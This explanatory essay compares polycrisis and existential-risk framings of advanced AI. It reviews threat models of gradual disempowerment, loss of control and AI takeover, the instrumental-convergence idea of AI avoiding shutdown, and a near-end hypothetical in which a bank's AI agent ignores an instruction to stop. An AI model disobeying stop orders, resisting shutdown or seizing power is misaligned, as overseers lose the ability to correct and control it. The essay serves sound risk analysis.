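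AI can make a crisis more likely but less damaging. For example, if AI doubled the yearly chance of a cyberattack from 0.10 to 0.20 but helped defenders halve the damage from 50 units to 25, the expected yearly harm would remain 5 units.

Relying on a dampener can create a new weakness. Suppose AI warnings reduce a flood's damage from 50 units to 25, so a town closes its old warning service. If the AI then fails during a flood, the damage rises to 100. If it fails in one of every ten floods, the average damage is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 100 = 32.5 units, so the town is still better off than it was without AI. It would be worse off if the AI failed in more than a third of floods. Keeping the old service as a backup would avoid most of this danger, but the town would have to pay for it even in years when it wasn't needed.

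The UN's scenarios suggest that whether AI dampens a crisis depends on politics as well as technology. In the two hopeful scenarios, countries first cooperate against a pandemic or a cyber failure, and then share better AI as a result. In the scenario where cooperation collapses, AI dampens the crisis only for the countries that have it, and makes the world more unequal.

### How to tell the roles apart

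Cyberattacks provide the strongest case for AI as an accelerant. AI models can now find software flaws quickly, but defenders can use the same models, so easier discovery does not necessarily increase the number of successful attacks. If AI is an accelerant, successful attacks of a given size should become more frequent, especially against organisations that are slow to update their software. Researchers testing this would have to allow for better detection, which can raise the number of recorded attacks even if the actual number stays the same.

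The best evidence that AI is an amplifier is that many organisations now depend on the same AI models and data centres, so a drought or military strike can disrupt services far away. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues more broadly that advanced AI chiefly amplifies human strategies, bad incentives and weak institutions, rather than being an outside enemy. This is plausible but hard to test, because almost any disaster involves some human weakness. A narrower prediction is that similar shocks will do more damage where people rely more on AI. A test should compare places of similar wealth, because rich places use more AI and also have more to lose.

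A shared fault is a less speculative example of an independent threat than machines escaping human control, the example people often have in mind. A faulty update to a widely used AI model could disrupt many countries without any other crisis, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024. The disruption would have to be much worse to count as a catastrophe, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the claim that AI could cause severe disruption is weaker than the claim that it could cause extinction.

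That analysis also lists properties that could turn a local AI failure into a much larger one. AI systems could work in many fields, communicate quickly, use outside tools, carry out long sequences of actions and be in use almost everywhere. Together, these properties would make a catastrophe more plausible, though not certain, particularly if essential institutions used the same model.

AI is an independent threat if it can do great harm without another crisis. A loss of control could meet this definition even if it had human causes, such as companies rushing to beat their competitors, because commercial competition is a normal condition rather than a crisis. The clearest evidence that AI is an independent threat would be serious harm that began with an AI system in a peaceful, prosperous country.

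Waiting for such evidence could take decades. In the invented example, the independent disaster has a 1% chance each year, so there is a 60% chance that it would not happen in 50 years. An accelerant would also be hard to detect. Even without AI, there is a 26% chance of at least two crises in ten years. If AI doubled the yearly chance of a crisis, that figure would rise to 62%. Two or more crises in a decade would therefore be only modest evidence that AI was an accelerant.

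A correlation also cannot show which of two things influences the other. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* explains that if one event is more likely when a second occurs, the second is also more likely when the first occurs. If wars were more common when armies were adopting AI quickly, then fast adoption would also be more common in wartime. AI might be causing wars, or governments might be buying AI because they expect to fight.

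Studying near misses could answer this question sooner than studying disasters, because near misses are more common. Investigators could examine each false missile alarm, power failure or interrupted cyberattack and ask what would have happened without AI. If the incident would not have begun, AI was an accelerant if another crisis was already under way and an independent threat if not. If the incident would have begun anyway but done less damage, AI was an amplifier. This work would require militaries and companies to share records they now mostly keep secret.

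## Could interacting harms from AI add up to an existential catastrophe?

In principle, AI could cause many lesser harms that together weaken society until civilisation collapses, a small group gains permanent power, or people lose control to machines. Such harms could plausibly make one another worse, but nobody has measured how strongly they interact or reliably estimated how likely a catastrophe is. The claim that severe harm would become permanent is the hardest to defend, because societies have often recovered from linked crises.

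### The polycrisis threat model

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) examines one way AI could destroy humanity's long-term potential. He compares his approach to how NASA plans a space mission by studying failures that are plausible enough to matter, even if they are not inevitable. He claims only that his model is plausible enough to deserve more study.

Bales makes three assumptions about the coming decades:

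- No single government, company or person dominates the world.
- Change speeds up, but people can still follow it and respond, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions.
- No AI agent pursues its goal without limit, like the machine in a well-known thought experiment that conquers the world to make paperclips.

These assumptions rule out the conditions behind many earlier accounts of AI catastrophe, such as a superintelligent machine that outwits everyone within days. Bales asks whether disaster could still come in a world much like today's, but with AI that is far more capable and widely used. He makes three claims:

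1. AI causes several distinct harms.
2. The joint harm is much greater than the sum of the separate harms.
3. The result is bad enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

To illustrate the second claim, suppose cyberattacks alone would do 20 units of damage and false information alone would do 10. If the two together did 30 units, the harms would simply add up. If they did 60, the interaction would account for half the damage.

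Bales discusses seven harms: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, more widely available weapons, accidents, lower wages and employment, and the concentration of wealth and power. The evidence for them is uneven. For example, AI's ability to find software flaws is much better documented than any effect on election results.

The size of the interaction also depends on how an analyst divides up the harms. Suppose a telephone fraud needs both a cloned voice and stolen personal data. If an analyst counts these as two harms, neither does any damage alone and all the damage comes from their interaction, but if the analyst counts the fraud as one harm, there is no interaction. Bales wants analysts to use divisions that are natural and useful, but people can reasonably disagree about which those are.

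### How AI could weaken society's response

Some harms could interact directly. For example, hackers might steal the knowledge needed to build a weapon that AI helped design. But Bales relies mainly on a more general mechanism, in which some of AI's harms reduce society's ability to solve problems, which makes the other harms worse. He describes four ways this could happen.

Unemployment and inequality could undermine the social contract. Bales draws on work by Peter Turchin, and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, on how inequality drives people to compete for places in the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow the elite, with support from people who feel left behind. A government facing unrest or a coup has less capacity to deal with other problems.

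Frequent AI disasters could exhaust society's resources. In Britain, Covid-19 took up so much medical, scientific and government effort that the health system had little spare capacity at peak times. People who live through one disaster after another may also become defeatist.

Powerful people might fail to act on a problem because their wealth protects them from it, so they may not notice how serious it is. For example, the shutdown of a public hospital matters less to someone who can afford a private one.

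False information could prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong. Rapid change would make agreement harder still, because even careful people would struggle to stay well informed.

These mechanisms are credible, but a crisis can also increase society's capacity. During the COVID-19 pandemic, which overloaded hospitals, scientists developed vaccines in less than a year.

The harms could also form a loop. False information might disrupt the economy, the resulting unemployment might alienate people, and alienated people might believe more falsehoods. Suppose the first round does 10 units of damage and each later round does a fraction *r* of the damage of the round before. If *r* is less than 1, the total is:

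10 / (1 − *r*)

The total is 20 units when *r* is 0.5 and 100 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the damage keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Bales likewise considers loops most worrying when their effect fades slowly or not at all. But he gives no measurements of how quickly it fades, so readers cannot tell whether such a loop would double the damage or multiply it by ten.

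### Three routes to catastrophe

Bales drops his three assumptions when he discusses the final outcome, because they describe only the world in which the trouble begins.

One route to existential catastrophe is extreme concentration of power. A few people, companies or countries might receive most of AI's benefits and use them to increase their lead. Surveillance and automated armies could help them keep power, while false information and weak institutions would make it harder for others to stop them. This could produce totalitarian states, monopolies with vast political influence, or a few countries that dominate the rest.

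People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Companies and governments that delegated decisions to faster, cheaper AI would outcompete those that did not, until AI made most of the decisions that shape society. Many systems would serve their owners' narrow interests. Others might pursue easily measured targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human well-being. Anyone who stopped using AI would fall behind, so people might keep using it even if they disliked the result.

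Finally, a deliberate takeover by AI would become easier. An AI system would need less ability to seize power if people had already given it much of that power, and a divided society would be slower to notice and resist. Bales mentions a similar explanation for the Spanish conquests in South America, where invaders could capture concentrated power in a single strike. He acknowledges that this point adds to existing arguments that some AI systems might seek power, and does not show on its own that a takeover would happen.

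### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Decisive risks involve a sudden, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent machine turning the world's resources to its own goal. Accumulative risks come from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The accumulative type resembles the Cascade Institute's model of stresses and triggers, except that the institute's model allows for recovery.

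Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, to trace a disruption through four stages. The disruption begins in one place, spreads through the system's connections, grows as one failure causes others, and pushes the whole system past a threshold. She applies this to economic, political and military systems. For example, citizens may resist government surveillance, which leads the government to watch them more closely.

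In a decisive catastrophe, one AI system reaches almost everything, and nothing effectively pushes back. In an accumulative one, many AI systems each damage a few areas, and the damage overlaps. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then the crisis begins:

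1. An AI-driven cyberattack on power grids causes blackouts across three continents.
2. Financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, collapse.
3. Riots spread, and years of AI-made falsehoods make it harder to restore order.
4. AI systems in healthcare and communications start to fail under the unfamiliar conditions.
5. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

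Kasirzadeh presents this as a thought experiment, so the figures are not forecasts. The scenario explains well how a shock that a healthy society could absorb might overwhelm a fragile one, but it contains much less about why the survivors could never rebuild.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen without a collapse or a trigger. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. A government that depends on workers for taxes and soldiers for defence cannot ignore them completely. If AI did the work and the fighting, citizens could lose much of their influence even if they kept the vote.

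People who lose influence in one area could then lose it in others. Companies run largely by AI could lobby for laws that suit them, while AI-made films and books could persuade people to hand more decisions to AI. At first, people might lose influence only relative to AI and even grow richer. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could eventually be unable to secure their basic needs.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that many individual decisions to delegate to AI may be rational. Humanity has no central authority to notice when these decisions add up to a loss of control. Humanity has historically been resilient because its many parts tend to fail in different ways, and that protection would weaken if everyone relied on similar AI systems.

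The three accounts complement one another:

| | Bales | Kasirzadeh | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What builds up | Harms that weaken society's response | Disruptions that make social systems fragile | Work and decisions that pass from people to AI |
| What brings the catastrophe | Lasting concentration of power, loss of control or an AI takeover | A shock to a fragile system | No single event |
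| What it adds | A reason why harms would be worse together | A way for a modest shock to cause a collapse | A way for people to lose power while the economy grows |

### Benefits and resistance

Bales sets aside AI's benefits and the ways one harm could limit another. For example, AI might help defenders against cyberattacks more than attackers, and a dramatic AI accident might lead to stricter regulation that also prevents other harms. He omits these effects because he is studying cases where things go badly wrong, and he expects the damaging effects to dominate there. This is a reasonable way to explore a danger, but not to judge its likelihood, because it selects the bad cases in advance.

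The omission could make the total damage much too low or much too high, even if each interaction is small. The seven harms form 21 pairs. If each harm did 10 units of damage alone, they would total 70. If the interaction within each pair added 2 units, the total would rise to 112, but if it removed 2, the total would fall to 28.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly objects that, in the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only makes matters worse and people offer little resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection from AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Countries also regulate AI differently, so people are unlikely to lose influence everywhere in the same way.

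But resistance would not necessarily make the world safer. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička thinks conflict over AI could turn violent or, if governments suppressed it, strengthen those already in power. Bales thinks unrest is also one way society could lose the capacity to solve its problems. The objection that people would resist is a good reason to doubt that humanity would be disempowered smoothly, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI's harms could lead to disaster.

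### Would everyone lose power?

Another objection is that gradual disempowerment mostly repackages older worries. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, argues that most people could lose influence, but probably not everyone. Owners of capital would still receive income from it, governments could tax AI, and leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Only a few governments and companies would need to cooperate. On this view, rule by a small elite is more likely, unless AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what people want. The notes include a guess that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

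This objection is less damaging to Bales, who already counts lasting rule by a small elite as an existential catastrophe. Property may also protect people less than the notes suggest. Owners need a state willing to enforce their rights, and people who could no longer earn wages would have little to fall back on if they lost their savings.

In the discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a researcher who co-wrote the disempowerment paper responded to a related criticism by saying that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, problems that require cooperation might remain unsolved. In an arms race, for example, AI diplomats might compete to make binding threats instead of reaching a settlement. The researcher was uncertain about this and thought it depended on whether cooperation becomes easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

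The notes also suggest that people could respond to gradual disempowerment as it emerged, when they would understand it better. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, since governments tend to respond to visible emergencies and neglect slow losses. Climate policy partly supports both views. Governments have had decades to understand global warming and have acted, but not quickly enough to prevent serious damage.

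### From severe harm to permanent harm

Western Europe suffered two world wars, an influenza pandemic and the Great Depression between 1914 and 1945, but most of its economies had passed their pre-war output by the early 1950s. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past collapses did not destroy humanity's future, and replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains. That is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread, but not to last forever, since most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

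Past recoveries may still be a poor guide. Jedlička warns of survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from cases that turned out well. No earlier society had to cope with machines that could think better than people. Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests a more specific concern. Past dictators depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to obey. If AI replaced these people, it would remove one of the main ways societies have recovered from bad government.

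But permanence is a very demanding condition. A dictatorship with a constant 2% chance of ending each year would have only a 13% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting five centuries. For it to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, its yearly chance of ending would have to be about 0.007%. Automated armies and surveillance might make a regime that secure. Bales argues that concentrated power could last a long time and might destroy humanity's potential, but he does not show that recovery would become almost impossible.

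*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a different burden of proof for each permanent outcome. Anyone who claims that AI could cause extinction must explain why nobody would survive, even though people live in many places and conditions. For irreversible collapse, they must explain why survivors could not build any civilisation with a worthwhile future, even one unlike today's. For permanent disempowerment, they must explain why people would have no realistic way to regain control.

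Permanent disempowerment is the easiest of these outcomes to connect to accumulating harms, because losing influence also weakens people's ability to recover. A blackout, by contrast, gives people an urgent reason to repair the grid.

Even a small chance of existential catastrophe could justify expensive precautions. If each of the three claims in the polycrisis model had a 30% chance of being true, given the claims before it, the chance of catastrophe would be about 3%. If each had a 3% chance, the chance of catastrophe would be about 0.003%. Someone could call the claims "plausible" in either case, and Bales gives no probabilities to help readers choose between them.

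### Can people still keep up?

Bales finished his article in February 2025. The following month, AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR reported that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours in a newer, harder set. If that length kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow a hundredfold in the two years that governments have given themselves to draft rules on autonomous weapons, and AI could then complete tasks that take a person more than a year of full-time work.

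Some institutions are adapting quickly. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They now limit each author to five submissions and require a video in which an author explains the work. This fits the assumption that people can keep up if they use AI tools and change their institutions. But a conference can change its rules far more easily than a country can change its laws. The need for such rules also shows that researchers can already produce results faster than they understand them.

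The assumption therefore looks weaker than it did in early 2025, but it has not clearly failed. AI's abilities have changed faster than society has; the American unemployment rate, for example, is still low. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls the difference between AI's capabilities and society's ability to control them a "capability–control gap". Capabilities and control have no common unit of measurement, and even a widening gap would not prove that control had failed, because existing safeguards might have been stronger than they needed to be.

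If people can no longer keep up with AI, the polycrisis model will describe the world less accurately, but the danger may be greater because institutions would have less time to correct mistakes and a sudden, decisive catastrophe would become more plausible. Bales adds that his model could be useful even if its assumptions hold only briefly, because choices made in that period might affect what follows.

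### Attempts to model the interactions

Researchers have begun to model parts of the process. Chin presents gradual loss of control as a flowchart in which AI spreads, replaces workers and leaves people unable to afford basic necessities. The flowchart helps identify where governments could intervene, for example by supporting people who lose their jobs. It does not measure how much one harm worsens another.

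*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a mathematical model of how an AI adviser could gain influence over one person. The person follows the advice at a rate ε and otherwise acts as usual. The next situation, *x*, is a random draw from a mixture of two distributions:

*x* ~ (1 − ε)*T* + ε*D*

Here *T* describes what tends to happen when the person acts alone, and *D* describes what tends to happen when the person follows the advice. If ε is 0.2, the advice determines about one action in five. The adviser can use its influence to gain more, which raises ε. A person can lose control this way without any change in their goals. For example, a driver whose navigation assistant is usually right may stop checking its directions and, a year later, be unable to find the route alone.

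This model includes the kind of feedback that accumulation arguments depend on, but it covers one person, not a whole society. It also leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a different road. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) also focuses on everyday use. It argues that harm could build up over many conversations even if none clearly broke a safety rule, but presents its scenario as an illustration rather than evidence.

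Kulveit and colleagues propose society-wide indicators of how much influence people have in each system and how changes in one system affect the others. Kasirzadeh recommends simulations, which researchers could check against historical data and controlled experiments.

Researchers could test the claim that harms are worse together on a smaller scale by comparing similar towns that had experienced a cyberattack, a wave of false information, both, or neither. Using the unaffected towns as a baseline, they could check whether the two problems together did more damage than the sum of what each did alone. Repeating the comparison over several years would also show whether towns with both problems took longer to recover.

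## How does the polycrisis framing of advanced AI differ from the existential-risk framing?

The polycrisis framing treats AI as one of many pressures on a connected world, while the existential-risk framing treats advanced AI as a danger that could by itself end humanity's future. Polycrisis researchers mainly want societies that can withstand many kinds of shock, and existential-risk researchers mainly want limits on the most powerful AI, but the two groups agree on several practical steps. In experiments, headlines about extinction did not consistently make people less worried about AI's present harms.

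### Two ways to study AI

The table shows the typical differences, though many researchers don't fit neatly on one side.

| | Polycrisis framing | Existential-risk framing |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers study | A web of systems, such as energy, finance and politics | One hazard, usually AI that surpasses people |
| How harm arrives | Several crises worsen one another | Often through one decisive event |
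| Timescale | Present harm and the next few decades | A future event with permanent effects |
| Probabilities | Rarely used | Often used, mostly from expert opinion |
| Main remedy | Make societies more resilient | Restrict dangerous AI or make it safe |

Kasirzadeh associates the conventional existential-risk view with the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. This view often rests on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, so a very intelligent AI won't necessarily have good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for similar intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

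Together, these claims imply that a powerful AI could harm people while pursuing a harmless goal. In an example attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, begins its *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty by claiming that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

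The Cascade Institute starts from the world's systems instead. Its partners include the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the Stockholm Resilience Centre, according to the institute's *Polycrisis*. Christopher Collins of the institute and Matt Boulous wrote in *The Globe and Mail* about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and named chaos and a lack of accountability as the most imminent threat. Pérez-Ortiz wants AI developers to consider ecosystems and long-term effects on the planet as well as the people who use their products.

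Both framings cover short and long timescales. Many existential-risk researchers think dangerous AI could arrive within years, and climate change, which is central to most accounts of the polycrisis, will last for centuries. Existential-risk researchers, however, give special weight to permanence, because a catastrophe that ended civilisation for good would also take away everything later generations might have had.

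Writers who use the existential-risk framing are also more willing to use probabilities. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent saw a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Taken literally, a 5% chance of losing eight billion people equals 400 million expected deaths, which would make AI one of the most urgent problems in the world, but the 5% figure is an opinion about an event with no precedent.

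Polycrisis researchers usually avoid such figures because interacting systems are hard to predict. Omitting the figures avoids false precision, but makes it difficult to say which of the many dangers these researchers study matters most.

### Researchers who combine the two

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge works on both existential and systemic risk. According to CSER's *Global systemic risk*, researchers on global catastrophes have made few connections between their work and systemic risk, while researchers on systemic risk rarely consider the worst outcomes. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* also finds few links between the two fields.

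CSER's work on volcanoes shows what each field can add. It identified "pinch points", where important infrastructure lies close to volcanoes. A moderate eruption at one of these could do more damage worldwide than a larger eruption somewhere remote. This risk is easy to miss when studying only the size of eruptions or only everyday disruptions to trade.

CSER is also a partner in the Cascade Institute's polycrisis programme. Constantin Arnscheidt of CSER helped write a plan for the future of polycrisis research with the institute and two German research centres.

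Existential-risk research has broadened. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) notes that much of the early work assumed superintelligence, but later researchers also studied weaker systems and the dangers of many AI services interacting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* covers decisive and accumulative risks, as well as misuse and AI with the wrong goals. Bales and Kasirzadeh connect the two framings by asking how lesser harms could add up to an existential catastrophe.

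### The case against the polycrisis framing

Listing AI among many crises can make it look like an ordinary problem. On the Cascade Institute's list of global stresses, for example, AI ties with three others for affecting the most systems. If AI could cause extinction, a count of affected systems would leave out the most important fact about it.

Critics also say that the polycrisis framing offers no priorities. If every crisis worsens every other, a minister with a limited budget has no obvious place to start. Polycrisis researchers reply that policymakers can use the connections between crises to decide where to act, because a single measure can help with several of them. For example, a communications network that still works when the power grid fails would be useful in a storm, a war, a cyberattack or an emergency that nobody had predicted.

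The strength of this reply depends on whether one danger is much worse than the rest. If ten crises each have an expected harm of 5 units, a general measure that cuts total harm by 10% prevents 5 units, while a measure that halves the harm from one crisis prevents 2.5. But if one of the ten has an expected harm of 500 units, halving it prevents 250 units, while the general measure prevents only 54.5.

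General resilience might also do nothing against the worst AI dangers. Spare generators help a hospital survive a blackout, but they would not stop an AI system that could outwit the people running them. Proponents of the polycrisis framing therefore have a good answer to the criticism that it offers no priorities, but a much weaker answer to the criticism that it neglects a uniquely severe danger.

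### The case against the existential-risk framing

Research on a single hazard can overlook how vulnerable a society is. A virus designed with AI would kill fewer people in a country with spare hospital beds and trusted health officials than in one with neither. Existential-risk researchers can reply that prevention matters most when a hazard is so severe that no society could withstand it. This is a good argument about a hostile superintelligence, but not about most of the harms AI could cause before one exists.

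Other critics think that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is already harming. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disagrees with the editorial. A very large harm can deserve attention even if it is unlikely, just as homeowners have good reason to buy fire insurance although few houses burn down. This argument justifies some work on existential risk but does not determine how much.

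Britain's House of Lords took a position between the two framings. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that these fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. But the Lords did not rule out a catastrophe, and they noted that there were no early-warning indicators for one.

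The same article objects to the politics of the existential-risk framing. It argues that wealthy groups in the global North decide which danger counts as most important, "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". In Kenya, for example, misinformation had already done harm before large language models arrived.

Some critics also suspect that warnings about all-powerful AI serve the technology companies. That charge does not fit MIRI, which wants to ban the companies' most ambitious work. The objection about who decides is harder for MIRI to answer, because its draft treaty would initially give the main decisions to the United States and China.

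### Does one framing crowd out the other?

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether stories about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, on either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and the fourth read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

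The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. An adjusted *p*-value accounts for the researchers testing many hypotheses, since some will seem to be supported by chance. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Change in rating | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
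| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible without consistently reducing concern about immediate harm. Only the second study's fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction theory, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not repeat that result. Judging by its published figures, the third study had a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

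Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the potential impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The study is too limited to support the conclusion of *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Participants saw a handful of headlines, not years of news coverage, and they could rate themselves very worried about everything, whereas a minister or a charity has to choose where to spend time and money. Gilardi concludes more modestly, in a University of Zurich press release, that public debate should not be "either-or".

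The evidence on funding and policy is mostly individual cases. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests, but it also addressed discrimination, privacy and jobs. A few days later, as Britain held a summit on AI safety, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, including its effects on democracy and workers. Governments and donors were therefore still paying attention to present harms at the height of public discussion about extinction, though nobody knows whether they would have done more without it.

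A British decision offers some evidence that fear of extinction crowded out other concerns about AI. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute now concentrates on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. The evidence is weak, however, because the change also reflected a new political emphasis on national security.

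People who want action on existential risk may benefit from discussing immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. People become more concerned when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health.

Hoes and Gilardi did not test the opposite worry, that describing AI as one crisis among many makes extinction seem less important. Researchers could test this by having one group read a text about AI on its own and another group read the same text in a report on ten global crises.

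### How each framing would judge a limit on computing power

MIRI's draft treaty would limit how much computation developers can use to train AI. It sets three thresholds:

- Training with more than 10^22 operations would need monitoring and approval.
- Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations would be illegal.
- Any training with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal.

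By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold ten times the highest limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The proposal would let people keep using current AI applications that are safe.

Countries would enforce the limits mainly by controlling chips. They would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored site. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a typical rate for training, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the first threshold and five years to reach the last. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly quickly, but would struggle to train a very large model. Better algorithms could change that by reducing the computation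 needed for training, so the treaty would also restrict research on them.

From an existential-risk perspective, the main question is whether the limits would delay superintelligence long enough for people to make it safe. A loophole that let one country continue development in secret could defeat the treaty's purpose. Slower economic growth would be worth accepting if the treaty worked.

A polycrisis researcher would also ask how the treaty would affect other systems. It could relieve power grids by slowing the growth of data centres, and it could give workers and governments more time to adapt. It could also cause a financial crisis if investors suddenly lost confidence in AI companies, which make up a large part of the American stock market. If countries gathered their chips at a few monitored sites, one drought or military strike could disrupt more services. The treaty would do little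 about the surveillance and false information that existing models make possible.

War is the treaty's most serious side effect. As a last resort, the treaty would allow countries to attack facilities developing superintelligence. MIRI argues that governments might launch such attacks even without a treaty, and that inspections and a procedure for settling disputes would make them less likely. But a false accusation could still start a conflict, especially between nuclear powers.

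A hypothetical treaty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI shows why the two framings could lead to different conclusions. If the treaty added half a percentage point to the chance of a war that would kill 100 million people, it would cause 500,000 deaths on average. With eight billion people alive, it would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% would probably support the treaty. Someone who thinks nobody can estimate that chance would have much less reason to, and might give more weight to a war whose causes and effects are better understood.

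Kasirzadeh suggests combining the two approaches. International bodies would control the most advanced AI, much as they limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Separate regulators would watch for harm building up in areas such as finance and health and share their findings. The limit on computing power would be one of the international controls, but it would not replace the regulators' monitoring.

### Where the two recommend the same action

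Both framings support some of the early steps that MIRI proposes on the way to its treaty. The United States and China would promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and would set up secure channels between senior officials. For existential-risk researchers, these steps could build the trust needed for a stricter agreement, while for polycrisis researchers they would make it less likely that a cyberattack leads to a blackout and then a war.

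MIRI also wants countries to use the time gained by a treaty to make critical infrastructure more resilient, which is a central aim of the polycrisis approach. Stronger defences against cyberattacks would help whether the attacker was a criminal, a hostile state or an AI system outside human control.

Researchers who use either framing also have an interest in AI incident reporting. Suppose an AI agent at a bank ignored an instruction to stop and caused the bank's payment system to fail for two hours. An existential-risk researcher would want to know why the agent disobeyed and whether a more capable one could have resisted shutdown. A polycrisis researcher would want to know which other companies lost service and how long they took to recover. One report could cover all of this if regulators asked for it.

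Bales also tentatively recommends preventing extreme concentrations of power and protecting society's ability to think and act together. Both would make several AI harms easier to manage and could reduce the chance of an AI takeover. But these priorities can conflict with strict limits on AI. MIRI's treaty would restrain the most powerful companies by giving two governments a veto over the technology's future, so people who agree that concentrated power is dangerous could still disagree about whether to sign it.
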